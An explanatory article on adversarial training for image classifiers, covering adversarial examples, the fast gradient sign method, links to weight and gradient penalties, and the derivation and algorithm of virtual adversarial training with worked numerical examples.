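# Adversarial training as regularisation: virtual adversarial training and certified robustness

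## Adversarial examples, perturbation sets and regularisation

Adversarial training fits a machine-learning model to deliberately altered inputs. Before each training step, a search procedure makes the small changes to the inputs that most raise the model's error, and the model then trains on the changed versions. Image-recognition researchers proposed the method in 2013 and 2014, partly as a regulariser, which is a way to improve a model's accuracy on data outside its training set. It has since become the main practical defence against adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to make a model get them wrong.

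### Classifiers, losses and gradients

An image classifier takes in a picture as a list of numbers, one per pixel for greyscale and three per pixel for colour, usually scaled to run from 0 to 1. It outputs a probability for each class. A network that recognises handwritten digits has ten classes, and for one picture it might output 0.9 for "4", 0.08 for "9" and a little for each of the others. The final step, the softmax function, turns the network's raw scores into positive numbers that sum to one. The class with the highest probability is the classifier's answer.

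Training needs a single number, the loss, that measures how wrong an output is. For classifiers the loss is usually the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true class. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11, and a probability of 0.1 gives 2.3. Training computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's parameters (the weights of its connections, written θ) and moves the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.

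One can also differentiate the loss with respect to the input while holding the parameters fixed. Each entry of this input gradient is the rate at which the loss changes as one pixel value changes. If an entry is 2, brightening that pixel by 0.01 raises the loss by about 0.02. Nearly every attack on a classifier and nearly every form of adversarial training starts from the input gradient.

Four collections of labelled images recur in the experiments:

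- MNIST holds greyscale handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels, 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing.
- SVHN (Street View House Numbers) holds colour photographs of digits, cropped to 32 by 32 pixels; the catalogue of TensorFlow, a software library, lists 73,257 training images, 26,032 test images and 531,131 extra ones.
- CIFAR-10, which Krizhevsky describes in *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, holds 60,000 colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, 10,000 of them for testing.
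- ImageNet holds much larger photographs, and the version in common use has 1,000 classes and more than a million training images.

### Overfitting and regularisation

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, trained a small network with two hidden layers of 100 units on MNIST. It classified every training image correctly but misclassified 1.64% of the test images. Such a gap between training and test error indicates overfitting, meaning that some of what the network learned holds only for the training images.

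Regularisation is the general name for remedies. The textbook definition, which appears in lecture slides such as the University of Colorado's *Regularization* (2022), covers any change to a learning algorithm that aims to lower its error on new data but not its error on the training data. Weight decay is among the oldest. It adds a charge for large weights, so that in the notation of JMU's *Training Neural Networks*, another set of course slides, the quantity to minimise becomes

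$$L_\lambda(\mathbf{w}) = L(\mathbf{w}) + \lambda \|\mathbf{w}\|_2^2 ,$$

where **w** is the list of weights, the second term is λ times the sum of their squares, and λ sets how heavy the charge is. Large weights let a small difference in the input produce a large difference in the output, and the charge discourages them unless they pay for themselves in a better fit.

In *Dropout*, Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014) instead removed randomly chosen units and their connections from the network during training, so that no unit could rely on particular others being present. At test time, the whole network runs with smaller weights, which approximates an average over the many thinned networks sampled during training.

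Both remedies have drawbacks. Szegedy and colleagues also trained simple linear classifiers on MNIST. Raising λ from 0.0001 to 0.01 eliminated the gap between training and test error, but increased test error from 7.4% to 9.4%. A linear classifier hardly overfits MNIST to begin with, so the penalty had little overfitting to reduce.

### The discovery of adversarial examples

Szegedy and colleagues found that a network with a low test error can still misclassify images very close to ones it classifies correctly. They took a correctly classified image x and looked for the smallest alteration r that would make the network assign a chosen wrong class, while keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1. This problem is hard to solve exactly for a neural network, so they used an optimisation routine called L-BFGS to minimise a weighted sum of the size of r and the loss measured against the wrong class,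 and searched for the weighting at which the altered image just crossed into that class.

The search succeeded on every image they tried, for every network they studied. With AlexNet, then a leading ImageNet classifier, they produced altered pictures that look unchanged to a person but that the network labelled "ostrich". They named such inputs adversarial examples. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) had done similar work in computer security. Their paper *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, which first appeared in 2013, used gradients to build inputs that evade several widely used kinds of classifier.

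Random noise causes far fewer errors than adversarial alterations of similar size. On the MNIST network with two layers of 100 units, adversarial alterations averaging 0.058 per pixel (as a root mean square, on a scale from 0 to 1) made the network misclassify every training image. Gaussian noise of size 0.1 caused no errors, and noise of size 0.3 caused an error rate of 5%. Adversarial alterations are harmful because of their direction, and a random direction is almost never harmful.

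To test whether adversarial examples were a quirk of a single overfitted network, Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training set into two halves and trained networks on each. They made adversarial versions of the test images for a network trained on the first half, enlarged the alterations to size 0.1, and fed the results to a network of the same design trained on the second half. It got 43% of them wrong, against 2.7% for random noise of equal size. The two networks had no training image in common, so the weakness cannot come only from the peculiarities of one training sample. At the original size of about 0.06, the second network's error was just 5.9%, so the alterations still affected it, but much less than the network they were made for.

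This finding suggested that training on adversarial examples, with their correct labels, might improve a network in general if the examples expose a fault that different networks share. Szegedy and colleagues kept a pool of adversarial examples, continually replaced part of it with fresh ones, and mixed the pool into the training data of a network with two layers of 100 units. With weight decay and no dropout, the network's test error was below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% for a network of that size with weight decay alone and about 1.3% with careful use of dropout.

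The result is suggestive, but the advantage over dropout is only about ten digits in 10,000 test images, and Szegedy and colleagues called the experiments preliminary. The gain also appeared only when they altered the outputs of each layer inside the network as well as the images. The method was slow because each adversarial example required its own optimisation, and new examples had to be generated constantly as the network changed. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) judged it impractical for that reason and noted that nobody had shown it to improve on dropout on a leading benchmark.

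### Norms, radius and the perturbation set

"Slightly altered" needs an exact meaning before anyone can train against it or prove anything about it. Write the alteration as δ, the list of differences between the altered and the original pixel values. A norm condenses that list into one number, its size. The L∞ norm ("L-infinity") is the largest single difference, ignoring sign. The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences:

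$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| , \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2} .$$

If an attacker raises one pixel value by 3/255, lowers another by 4/255 and leaves the rest alone, the perturbation has an L∞ norm of 4/255 and an L2 norm of 5/255. The average alteration of 0.058 per pixel in the MNIST experiment corresponds to an L2 norm of about 1.6, since an MNIST image has 784 pixels.

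The perturbation set contains every alteration the attacker may use. The survey *Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the set of every δ whose norm is at most a chosen radius ε and which leaves all pixel values between 0 and 1.

A common choice for small colour images is the L∞ norm with ε = 8/255. Image files usually store each pixel value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so this radius allows a change of up to eight steps, about 3% of the range. A stored value of 100 can become anything from 92 to 108, while a value of 3 can become anything from 0 to 11, since values can't go below 0. The attacker can change all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image at once.

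The choice of norm matters as much as the radius. For a CIFAR-10 image, an L2 limit of 0.5 lets the attacker change a single value by half its range, which an L∞ limit of 8/255 forbids. The L∞ limit allows the attacker to shift all 3,072 values by 8/255, but that change has an L2 norm of about 1.7, which far exceeds the L2 limit. Neither perturbation set contains the other, and a model can resist perturbations from one set but not the other.

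A radius is justified by the assumption that no change within it alters what the picture shows. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that a classifier should not respond to differences below 1/255, because they disappear when a camera or file rounds the values. That argument is sound, but it only covers very small changes. A radius of 8/255 is eight times larger, and the radius of 0.25 that they used on MNIST is larger still. They defended 0.25 on the grounds that nearly all MNIST pixels are either ink or blank paper and that people read the altered digits easily. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), also treated the L∞ limit as a stand-in for visual similarity as people perceive it, and called for fuller notions of similarity. A small rotation of a picture changes many pixel values greatly without changing its meaning, but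 it lies outside all these sets.

### The min-max objective

Ordinary training chooses the parameters that minimise the average loss on the data as they come. Mądry and colleagues proposed to let the attacker move first. Their objective, where L is the loss, x an input, y its label, 𝒟 the distribution from which the data come and S the perturbation set, is

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}} \left[ \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \right] .$$

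The min-max objective is to choose the parameters that minimise the average, over the data, of the largest loss that any alteration in the permitted set S can cause. Suppose a picture has a loss of 0.1 unaltered and 2.3 under the worst alteration in S. Ordinary training uses the loss of 0.1, which leaves almost nothing to correct, while the min-max objective uses 2.3.

The search inside the brackets is the inner maximisation, and adjusting the parameters is the outer minimisation. Szegedy and colleagues had instead fixed the outcome, a wrong label, and looked for the smallest alteration that produced it. Fixing the size of the alteration and maximising the loss suits training better, because it gives every example a loss that the usual gradient methods can reduce.

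If the worst cross-entropy loss over S for a picture is below ln 2 (about 0.69), the true class keeps a probability above one half under every permitted alteration, so no attack within S can succeed on that picture. This guarantee requires finding the true maximum. But a neural network's loss has many separate peaks as a function of its input, and a practical search finds a high point that isn't guaranteed to be the highest. The survey *Optimization Problems for Machine Learning (2019)* accordingly warns that adding adversarial examples to the training data does not guarantee protection against new kinds of attack.

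The objective also needs the label y of every input. One can drop the label by asking a different question: how far does the model's output on the altered input depart from its own output on the original? Both outputs are lists of probabilities, and the usual measure of the difference between two such lists, P and Q, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i} .$$

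If a two-class model gives probabilities P = (0.9, 0.1) for the original input and Q = (0.6, 0.4) for the altered version, the divergence is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.4), or about 0.23 with natural logarithms. It is zero when P and Q are identical and positive otherwise. The order matters, since exchanging P and Q gives 0.31. If P puts all its weight on the true class, the formula reduces to the cross-entropy loss.

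### Two aims and the measures that go with them

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model classifies correctly. True robust accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly under every alteration in the perturbation set. It cannot exceed clean accuracy, because the set includes "no alteration". Adversarial accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly after a particular attack, so it is an upper bound on true robust accuracy. Certified accuracy is the share for which someone has proved that the model is correct under every alteration in the set, so it is a lower bound on true robust accuracy.

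Clean accuracy is the relevant measure when adversarial training is used as a regulariser, because the goal is better accuracy on ordinary inputs and there may be no attacker. Operators of a malware detector or face-recognition system need to know its robust accuracy, since they expect people to try to fool it.

Accuracy on new data and robustness to adversarial examples do not guarantee each other. Goodfellow and colleagues found that dropout, pretraining and model averaging, all of which can improve accuracy on new data, do not significantly reduce a model's vulnerability to adversarial examples. Conversely, a program that answers "7" to every picture is perfectly stable under attack but right only about one time in ten on MNIST. The linear classifiers of Szegedy and colleagues are a less extreme example. With λ at 0.0001, the average alteration needed to make the classifier fail on every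 training image was 0.062 per pixel. With λ at 1, it rose to 0.14, but the classifier got 20% of the unaltered test images wrong.

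## How training on single-step adversarial examples acts as a penalty

Goodfellow and colleagues replaced the slow L-BFGS search used by Szegedy and colleagues with a formula that needs only one gradient computation. Training on the resulting examples closely approximates adding a penalty for large input gradients to the loss.

### The fast gradient sign method

Write g for the input gradient. For a small alteration δ, the loss behaves roughly like a straight line:

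$$L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \approx L(\theta, x, y) + \sum_i g_i \delta_i .$$

Suppose the attacker works under an L∞ limit of ε. Each term of the sum involves one pixel, so the attacker can settle the pixels separately. Where g_i is positive, raising the pixel by the full ε adds most to the loss, and where g_i is negative, lowering it by ε does. The best alteration under the straight-line approximation is therefore

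$$\delta = \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(g) .$$

Goodfellow and colleagues named this the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). Backpropagation, which computes gradients during ordinary training, gives g in one extra pass.

With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, the method made a softmax classifier with no hidden layers misclassify 99.9% of the test images. A maxout network, whose units each output the largest of several linear functions, misclassified 89.4% of them and gave its wrong answers an average probability of 97.6%.

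Goodfellow and colleagues took these results as evidence that adversarial examples arise because networks behave fairly linearly around their inputs, not because deep networks are extremely nonlinear, as others had speculated. They reasoned that a linear approximation could not find damaging alterations so well otherwise. Engineers design networks this way on purpose because near-linear units are easier to train.

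### Why many small changes add up

A single linear unit computes the weighted sum w·x of n inputs. Changing each input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the sum by ε times the total of the weights' absolute values, or εmn if the average absolute weight is m. The L∞ size of this change is ε however many inputs there are, so Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that its effect on the sum can grow in proportion to n.

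Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues corrected this estimate in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018). Engineers usually start training from random weights whose typical size shrinks as 1/√n, which keeps the unit's output in a steady range. The largest possible change in the sum then grows in proportion to √n. For example, if the unit reads the 784 pixels of an MNIST image and every weight has size 1/28, changing each pixel by 0.1 in the worst direction moves the sum by 0.1 × 784/28 = 2.8. Changes of the same size with random signs typically move it by only 0.1, because most of them cancel. For a colour image of 256 by 256 pixels, the worst direction moves the sum by about 44, while random signs still move it by about 0.1.

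Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that vulnerability grows with √n in a wide class of untrained networks. To test whether this holds after training, they enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to as many as 256 pixels per side by copying neighbouring pixels, which adds inputs but no information. Vulnerability still grew with √n in the trained networks, while clean accuracy stayed the same. Strong adversarial training slowed this growth and eventually removed it, but lowered accuracy somewhat.

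### The worst-case loss and the dual norm

Putting the FGSM alteration back into the straight-line approximation gives an increase in loss of ε Σ|g_i|. The sum of absolute values is the L1 norm of the gradient. Other limits on the attacker lead to other norms, and the general rule uses the dual norm, written with a star:

$$\|g\|_* = \max_{\|\delta\| \le 1} \sum_i g_i \delta_i , \qquad \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \approx L(\theta, x, y) + \varepsilon \|g\|_* .$$

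The dual norm of g is the largest first-order increase in the loss that an alteration of size 1 can cause. Suppose an input has two pixels and g = (3, −4). Under an L∞ limit of ε, the attacker uses (ε, −ε) and raises the loss by 7ε to first order, so the dual norm is the L1 norm, 7. Under an L2 limit, the attacker moves along the gradient, using (0.6ε, −0.8ε), and the increase is 5ε, because the L2 norm is its own dual. If the limit applies to the sum of the absolute changes, the attacker changes only the second pixel and the increase is 4ε, so the dual norm is the largest absolute entry of g. Lyu, Huang and Liang (2015), in *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples*, derived the best alteration and the resulting penalty for the whole family of such norms, with FGSM as one case.

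For training, Goodfellow and colleagues mixed the ordinary loss with the loss on the altered input:

$$\tilde{L} = \alpha L(\theta, x, y) + (1-\alpha) L(\theta, x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g), y) .$$

They set α to 0.5 in all their experiments, a first guess that worked well enough. The ordinary loss appears in both halves of the mixture and the increase due to the attack appears only in the second, so to first order the mixture equals L + (ε/2)‖g‖₁, as Simon-Gabriel and colleagues showed. The added term penalises a steep loss at the training inputs, whereas weight decay penalises large weights wherever the data lie.

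### Logistic regression, where the attack is exact

Logistic regression separates two classes, labelled +1 and −1, with a single weighted sum. Its loss on an input is log(1 + e^(−M)), where M = y(w·x + b) is the margin, which is positive when the answer is right and large when the classifier is confident. An alteration δ changes the margin by y(w·δ) and nothing else, so the FGSM alteration is the true worst case within the L∞ limit. It lowers the margin by ε‖w‖₁, and the worst-case loss is exactly

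$$\log\left(1 + e^{\,\varepsilon\|w\|_1 - y(w\cdot x + b)}\right) .$$

Let w = (2, −1, 0.5), b = 0, x = (0.5, −0.5, 1), the label +1 and ε = 0.1. The margin is 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2, and the loss is 0.127. The attack subtracts 0.1 from the first and third inputs and adds 0.1 to the second, giving (0.4, −0.4, 0.9). Since ‖w‖₁ is 3.5, the margin falls by 0.35 to 1.65 and the loss rises to 0.176. The first-order formula gives 0.169, which is slightly low because it doesn't account for the loss curve steepening as the margin shrinks.

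An L1 weight penalty would instead add λ‖w‖₁ to the loss of every example. The same classifier, with λ and ε both at 0.1, treats inputs with other margins as follows:

| Margin before attack | Ordinary loss | Worst-case loss | Increase from attack | L1 weight penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2.127 | 2.441 | 0.314 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.127 | 0.176 | 0.049 | 0.35 |
| 8 | 0.00034 | 0.00048 | 0.00014 | 0.35 |

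When an answer is confident and correct, the adversarial penalty almost vanishes, but the weight penalty does not change. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore described L1 weight decay as the more pessimistic of the two. The first row shows the drawback of adversarial training. A model that fits its data badly has many small or negative margins, where adversarial training acts like a heavy weight penalty and worsens the fit.

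The L1 penalty's pessimism also hurt in practice. Goodfellow and colleagues got good results from adversarial training of maxout networks on MNIST with ε = 0.25. When they instead applied an L1 penalty to the first layer, even a coefficient of 0.0025, a hundred times smaller than ε, left the network stuck at more than 5% error on the training data. Smaller coefficients let the network train but did not improve its results on test images.

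### Exact equivalence for linear models

For some linear models, guarding against an attacker and penalising the weights are exactly the same problem. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, proved this for the support vector machine, a linear classifier that uses the hinge loss. The hinge loss is 1 − M for margins below 1 and zero for larger ones. Suppose the attacker has a single budget c to divide among all the training inputs. Then

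$$\min_{w,b} \; \max_{\sum_i \|\delta_i\| \le c} \; \sum_i \max\bigl(0,\, 1 - y_i(w\cdot(x_i+\delta_i) + b)\bigr) = \min_{w,b} \; c\,\|w\|_* + \sum_i \max\bigl(0,\, 1 - y_i(w\cdot x_i + b)\bigr) .$$

The right-hand side is the usual regularised support vector machine, except that the standard version squares the norm, which only changes the scale of c. The theorem requires training data that no linear boundary separates perfectly, so that for any w and b some training input lies on the wrong side. That input's hinge loss rises one for one as its margin falls, so an attacker who applies the whole perturbation budget to it raises the total loss by exactly c‖w‖_*. Dividing the budget among several inputs can't raise the total further, because no example's loss rises faster than one for one.

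In practice, adversarial training gives every input its own radius ε instead of a shared budget. The worst-case hinge loss on an input with margin M is then max(0, 1 − M + ε‖w‖_*). Inputs with large margins contribute no penalty, much as in logistic regression, so the objective no longer matches one with a fixed weight penalty.

Linear regression gives similar results. *Understanding Adversarial Training* records an identity for ridge regression, which penalises the L2 norm of the weights: fitting the data under the worst change to the whole table of inputs, within one overall limit, is the same as adding that penalty (*Understanding Adversarial Training* (2015) states it for an unsquared error). With a separate radius for each input, Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, wrote the worst-case squared error on one example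 as

$$\bigl(|y - w\cdot x| + \varepsilon\|w\|_*\bigr)^2 .$$

When perturbations are limited in L∞ norm, adversarial training of linear regression closely resembles the lasso, which adds an L1 weight penalty to the squared error. On records of 442 diabetes patients, the two methods gave nearly identical weights over a range of penalty strengths. They coincide exactly only under extra assumptions about the data and the perturbation radius. When there are more weights than examples, many settings of the weights fit the training data perfectly, and Ribeiro and colleagues proved that adversarial training with a small enough radius selects the one with the smallest dual norm.

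All these proofs rely on the fact that in a linear model, an alteration δ changes the output by w·δ, whatever the input. In a deep network, the gradient differs between inputs and also changes as an input moves within its perturbation set, so no single norm of the weights gives the worst-case change. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that L1 weight decay does not match the worst case even for a softmax classifier with no hidden layers. It penalises the weights as if the attacker could do the worst to each class's score independently, but usually no single alteration does that.

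Xu and colleagues extended their theorem to kernel machines, which apply a linear classifier to transformed inputs, but the attacker in that version perturbs the transformed inputs rather than the pixels. For deep networks, we have only the first-order approximation, which ignores curvature. The loss can be flat at a training image and steep a short distance away, and single-step training often fails against attacks that take several smaller steps.

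### The MNIST experiments

Goodfellow and colleagues first added FGSM training to a maxout network that already used dropout. Its test error fell from 0.94% to 0.84%, or ten fewer errors per 10,000 digits. They then enlarged the network from 240 to 1,600 units per layer. Without adversarial training, the larger network overfit and its error rose to 1.14%. They also changed the stopping rule, ending training when the error on adversarial versions of held-out images no longer improved. With both changes, adversarial training gave an average error of 0.782% over five runs with different random seeds (0.77% in four runs and 0.83% in one).

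The enlarged network gives better evidence of regularisation, because it had been overfitting and then misclassified about 36 fewer digits in 10,000. Some of that improvement may come from the new stopping rule. The final error rate was also statistically indistinguishable from the 0.79% that a deep Boltzmann machine with dropout had reached without adversarial examples.

The effect on adversarial error was much larger. At ε = 0.25, this kind of network misclassified 89.4% of FGSM examples without adversarial training and 17.9% with it. The adversarially trained network misclassified 19.6% of the examples made for the original network. It remained overconfident, assigning an average probability of 81.4% to its wrong answers on adversarial examples. These figures come from the attack used in training, so they are weak evidence of how the network would perform against a stronger one.

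Random noise of the same size gave almost no protection. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one network with ε randomly added to or subtracted from every pixel, and another with noise drawn uniformly from between −ε and ε. FGSM examples fooled them 86.2% and 90.4% of the time, respectively. Noise fails because, in the straight-line approximation, g·δ averages to zero over random draws, so there is no first-order penalty on the gradient. Noise does penalise curvature, but that effect shrinks with the square of the noise size, so for small alterations it is much weaker than a first-order penalty.

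### Penalising the gradient directly

If adversarial training works mainly by penalising the size of the gradient, one could add that penalty to the loss directly, without adversarial examples. Drucker and Le Cun did this in 1992 to improve accuracy on new data, and called it double backpropagation. Lyu and colleagues applied the L2 version to a maxout network with dropout and reached 0.78% error on MNIST, against the 0.84% that Goodfellow and colleagues first reported for FGSM. This comparison doesn't show which norm is better, because the alterations of Lyu and colleagues had an L2 size of 1, while an FGSM alteration of 0.25 on every MNIST pixel has an L2 size of 7.

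Simon-Gabriel and colleagues compared gradient penalties with training on adversarial examples over a range of strengths, using CIFAR-10 networks of identical design. The two methods produced nearly the same curves for gradient size, vulnerability and accuracy, and the choice between the L1 and L2 norms made little difference after rescaling. However, their test attacks were only 0.5% of the pixel range, where a first-order approximation should be accurate. They also found that gradients kept shrinking on the training images while growing on the test images. The penalty acts only at the training inputs, and its effect carries over imperfectly to new ones.

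Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, found a less close match between a gradient penalty and adversarial training. They penalised the squared L2 norm of the gradient in networks for MNIST, SVHN and a third image set. These networks resisted FGSM examples made for other networks, often better than adversarially trained ones did at large ε, but seemed vulnerable to examples made for themselves. The tuning may partly explain this, because Ross and Doshi-Velez chose the penalty's strength by accuracy on examples made for other networks. The penalty slightly more than doubled training time per batch, while FGSM training roughly tripled it.

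For years gradient penalties did not compete with adversarial training on ImageNet. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, came close with an L1 penalty on a Swin Transformer, a modern image network. They compared it with three-step adversarial training and measured accuracy with AutoAttack, a standard battery of attacks:

| L∞ radius | Gradient penalty | Three-step adversarial training |
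|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean accuracy) | 77.78% | 77.20% |
| 1/255 | 72.04% | 72.46% |
| 2/255 | 66.20% | 67.38% |
| 4/255 | 51.58% | 56.12% |

The penalty took about 63% of the computing time. Its shortfall grows from 0.4 to 4.5 percentage points as the radius increases, as one would expect of a method that controls only the slope at the starting point. However, the adversarial training used a radius of 4/255 throughout, which may have worsened its results at the smaller radii.

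Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues traced the earlier failures to the activation function, the curve that each unit applies to its weighted sum. The common ReLU function is zero for negative sums and a straight line for positive ones, so its slope jumps at zero. When they trained a ResNet-50, an older design, with ReLU units and the gradient penalty, clean accuracy dropped sharply and robustness barely rose. When they replaced ReLU with a smooth function and kept the penalty, the same network did about as well as it did with adversarial training. The CIFAR-10 networks of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also used ReLU but did not fail this way, perhaps because the attacks there were about a third as large.

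## How virtual adversarial training works without labels

FGSM needs the true label of every input. Labelling is slow and expensive because a person usually has to look at each picture, while unlabelled pictures are often plentiful. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2015), in *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training*, replaced the label with the model's current prediction, and they extended the method in *Virtual Adversarial Training* (2017). Virtual adversarial training (VAT) searches for the small change to each input that most alters the model's prediction, then trains the model to alter its prediction less in response to that change. Because this process needs no labels, VAT suits semi-supervised learning, in which only some of the training inputs have labels.

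### The objective

Write p(x, θ) for the list of class probabilities that the model outputs for an input x, and θ̂ for the parameters as they stand at the current training step. The KL divergence measures how far an alteration δ moves the output:

$$D(\delta) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(p(x,\hat\theta) \,\|\, p(x+\delta,\hat\theta)\bigr) .$$

The virtual adversarial perturbation δ_v is the alteration with the largest D(δ) among all those whose L2 norm is at most ε. With N_l labelled and N_u unlabelled inputs, VAT minimises

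$$\frac{1}{N_l}\sum_{\text{labelled}} L(\theta,x,y) \;+\; \frac{\alpha}{N_l+N_u}\sum_{\text{all}} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(p(x,\hat\theta)\,\|\,p(x+\delta_v,\theta)\bigr) .$$

The first term is the cross-entropy loss. The second, weighted by α, is a smoothness penalty that grows with the change in the model's output when its input changes slightly. If the true label replaced p(x, θ̂), the penalty would become the loss on an ordinary adversarial example.

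The name "virtual" refers to the predictions that serve as labels. Miyato and colleagues justified them by arguing that, with many labelled samples, the model's output should be close to the true class probabilities. That argument is weakest when labels are scarce, which is when unlabelled data is most needed. The penalty also cannot train a classifier by itself, because it is zero for a model that gives every picture the same probabilities, and only the labelled term rules that model out.

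### Why the gradient at the input is zero

Following the gradient of D from δ = 0, as in FGSM, cannot find δ_v because that gradient is always zero. D is smallest at δ = 0, where the two outputs are identical, and a smooth function has zero gradient at its minimum.

A two-class linear model makes this concrete. Let the probability of the first class be p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), with the score s = w·x + b. The gradient of D with respect to δ works out as

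$$\nabla D(\delta) = \bigl(p(x+\delta) - p(x)\bigr)\, w ,$$

where p(x) now means the first-class probability at x. At δ = 0 the bracket is zero. In ordinary adversarial training on an input of the first class, the label 1 replaces the p(x) after the minus sign. The bracket is then p(x) − 1, and FGSM has a direction to follow.

### From curvature to an eigenvector

Since D and its slope both vanish at δ = 0, the first term that matters is the curvature:

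$$D(\delta) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\mathsf T} H \delta .$$

H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of D at δ = 0. Each entry gives the rate at which the slope along one pixel changes as another pixel changes. H is symmetric, so it has a set of perpendicular directions, its eigenvectors, along which it acts by plain multiplication. Multiplying the j-th eigenvector by H stretches it by a factor λ_j, the eigenvalue. If δ has components c_1, c_2 and so on along these directions, then

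$$\delta^{\mathsf T} H \delta = \sum_j \lambda_j c_j^2 , \qquad \sum_j c_j^2 \le \varepsilon^2 .$$

The worst perturbation within the limit, δ_v, is approximately ε times the unit eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, λ_1, so the penalty is approximately ½ε²λ_1.

*Understanding Regularization by Virtual Adversarial Training, Ladder Networks and Others* (Abbas, Kivinen and Raiko, 2016) identified H as a Fisher information matrix, a standard measure of how sharply a probability distribution responds to a change in something it depends on, here the input. For a ten-class classifier, H therefore has at most nine non-zero eigenvalues, however many pixels the input has, because the ten probabilities must sum to one and so can vary in only nine independent ways.

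### Finding the direction without computing the Hessian

For a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 values, H has about 9.4 million entries, and the time to compute its eigenvectors grows with the cube of the number of input values. Training would have to repeat this computation for every image at every step. Miyato and colleagues avoided it with two standard numerical methods.

Power iteration finds the dominant eigenvector of H by starting from a random direction d, replacing d with Hd, rescaling the result to length 1, and repeating. Each multiplication scales the component along the j-th eigenvector by λ_j, so the component with the largest eigenvalue grows relative to the others. If λ_1 is ten times λ_2 and the two components start out equal, the first is ten times the second after one step and a hundred times after two. The method fails only if the random start is exactly perpendicular to the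 dominant eigenvector, which practically never happens.

The finite-difference method supplies Hd without H. The Hessian describes how the gradient changes, so the change in the gradient over a tiny step ξd, divided by ξ, is approximately Hd:

$$Hd \approx \frac{\nabla D(\xi d) - \nabla D(0)}{\xi} = \frac{\nabla D(\xi d)}{\xi} .$$

The zero gradient that made FGSM fail also eliminates the second term, so one backpropagation is enough. The division by ξ can be skipped too, because the next step rescales the result to length 1. Miyato and colleagues used ξ = 10⁻⁶ throughout. The documentation for Shadow, a software library that includes VAT, warns that the perturbation can collapse to length zero if ξ is too small. Hd can also be computed exactly, but Miyato and colleagues chose not to in 2015 because the exact method was awkward to program in some deep-learning software of the time.

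### The algorithm

One training step of VAT runs as follows.

1. Draw a minibatch, a small random sample of inputs, from the labelled and unlabelled data together, and ignore any labels.
2. For each input x, compute the prediction p(x, θ̂) and store it as a constant.
3. Draw a random direction d of length 1, by drawing a Gaussian random number for each pixel and dividing the list by its L2 norm.
4. Compute the gradient g of D at δ = ξd and replace d by g/‖g‖₂. Do this K times.
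5. Set δ_v = εd.
6. Holding δ_v and the stored predictions constant, compute the gradient with respect to θ of the average divergence between the stored predictions and the predictions at x + δ_v.
7. Multiply that gradient by α, add the gradient of the cross-entropy loss on a minibatch of labelled inputs, and update the parameters.

Step 4 takes K backpropagations, and steps 6 and 7 take one each, for a total of K + 2. With K = 1, each update takes three backpropagations, compared with one in ordinary training. The two minibatches can differ in size. For semi-supervised MNIST, Miyato and colleagues used 64 labelled inputs for the loss and 256 inputs, both labelled and unlabelled, for the penalty.

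The 2017 paper is inconsistent about step 5. Its equation 14 multiplies the normalised gradient by ε, but its printed Algorithm 1 leaves the factor out. As printed, the algorithm would make every perturbation one unit long, whatever the value of ε. The omission is almost certainly a slip, because the algorithm in the 2015 paper returns εd, and both Shadow and CleverHans, a library of attacks, multiply by ε. The factor matters a good deal in practice, because the commands in *vat tf*, the code that Miyato and colleagues released, set ε to 10 for CIFAR-10 without data augmentation and to 2.5 for SVHN.

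Together, steps 2 and 6 treat the perturbation and the prediction at the unaltered input as constants, although both depend on the parameters θ. In the 2015 experiments, the perturbation's derivative with respect to θ was so volatile that Miyato and colleagues could not regularise effectively with it, and ignoring it improved accuracy on new data. Fixing the prediction at the unaltered input improved accuracy further. With that prediction fixed, a training step only pulls the prediction at the altered input towards it. Otherwise, the step could also lower the penalty by pulling the prediction at the unaltered input towards the one at the altered input.

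### A worked example with two inputs

Return to the two-class linear model and let w = (3, 4) and ε = 0.2. The Hessian is

$$H = p(1-p)\, w w^{\mathsf T} = p(1-p)\begin{pmatrix} 9 & 12 \\ 12 & 16 \end{pmatrix} .$$

For any direction d, the product Hd equals p(1 − p)(w·d) times w, so it lies along w. Starting from d = (1, 0) at p = 0.5, the product is (2.25, 3), which rescales to (0.6, 0.8). One power step therefore finds the exact direction, and further steps leave it unchanged. The dominant eigenvalue is p(1 − p)‖w‖² = 25p(1 − p), and the other is zero.

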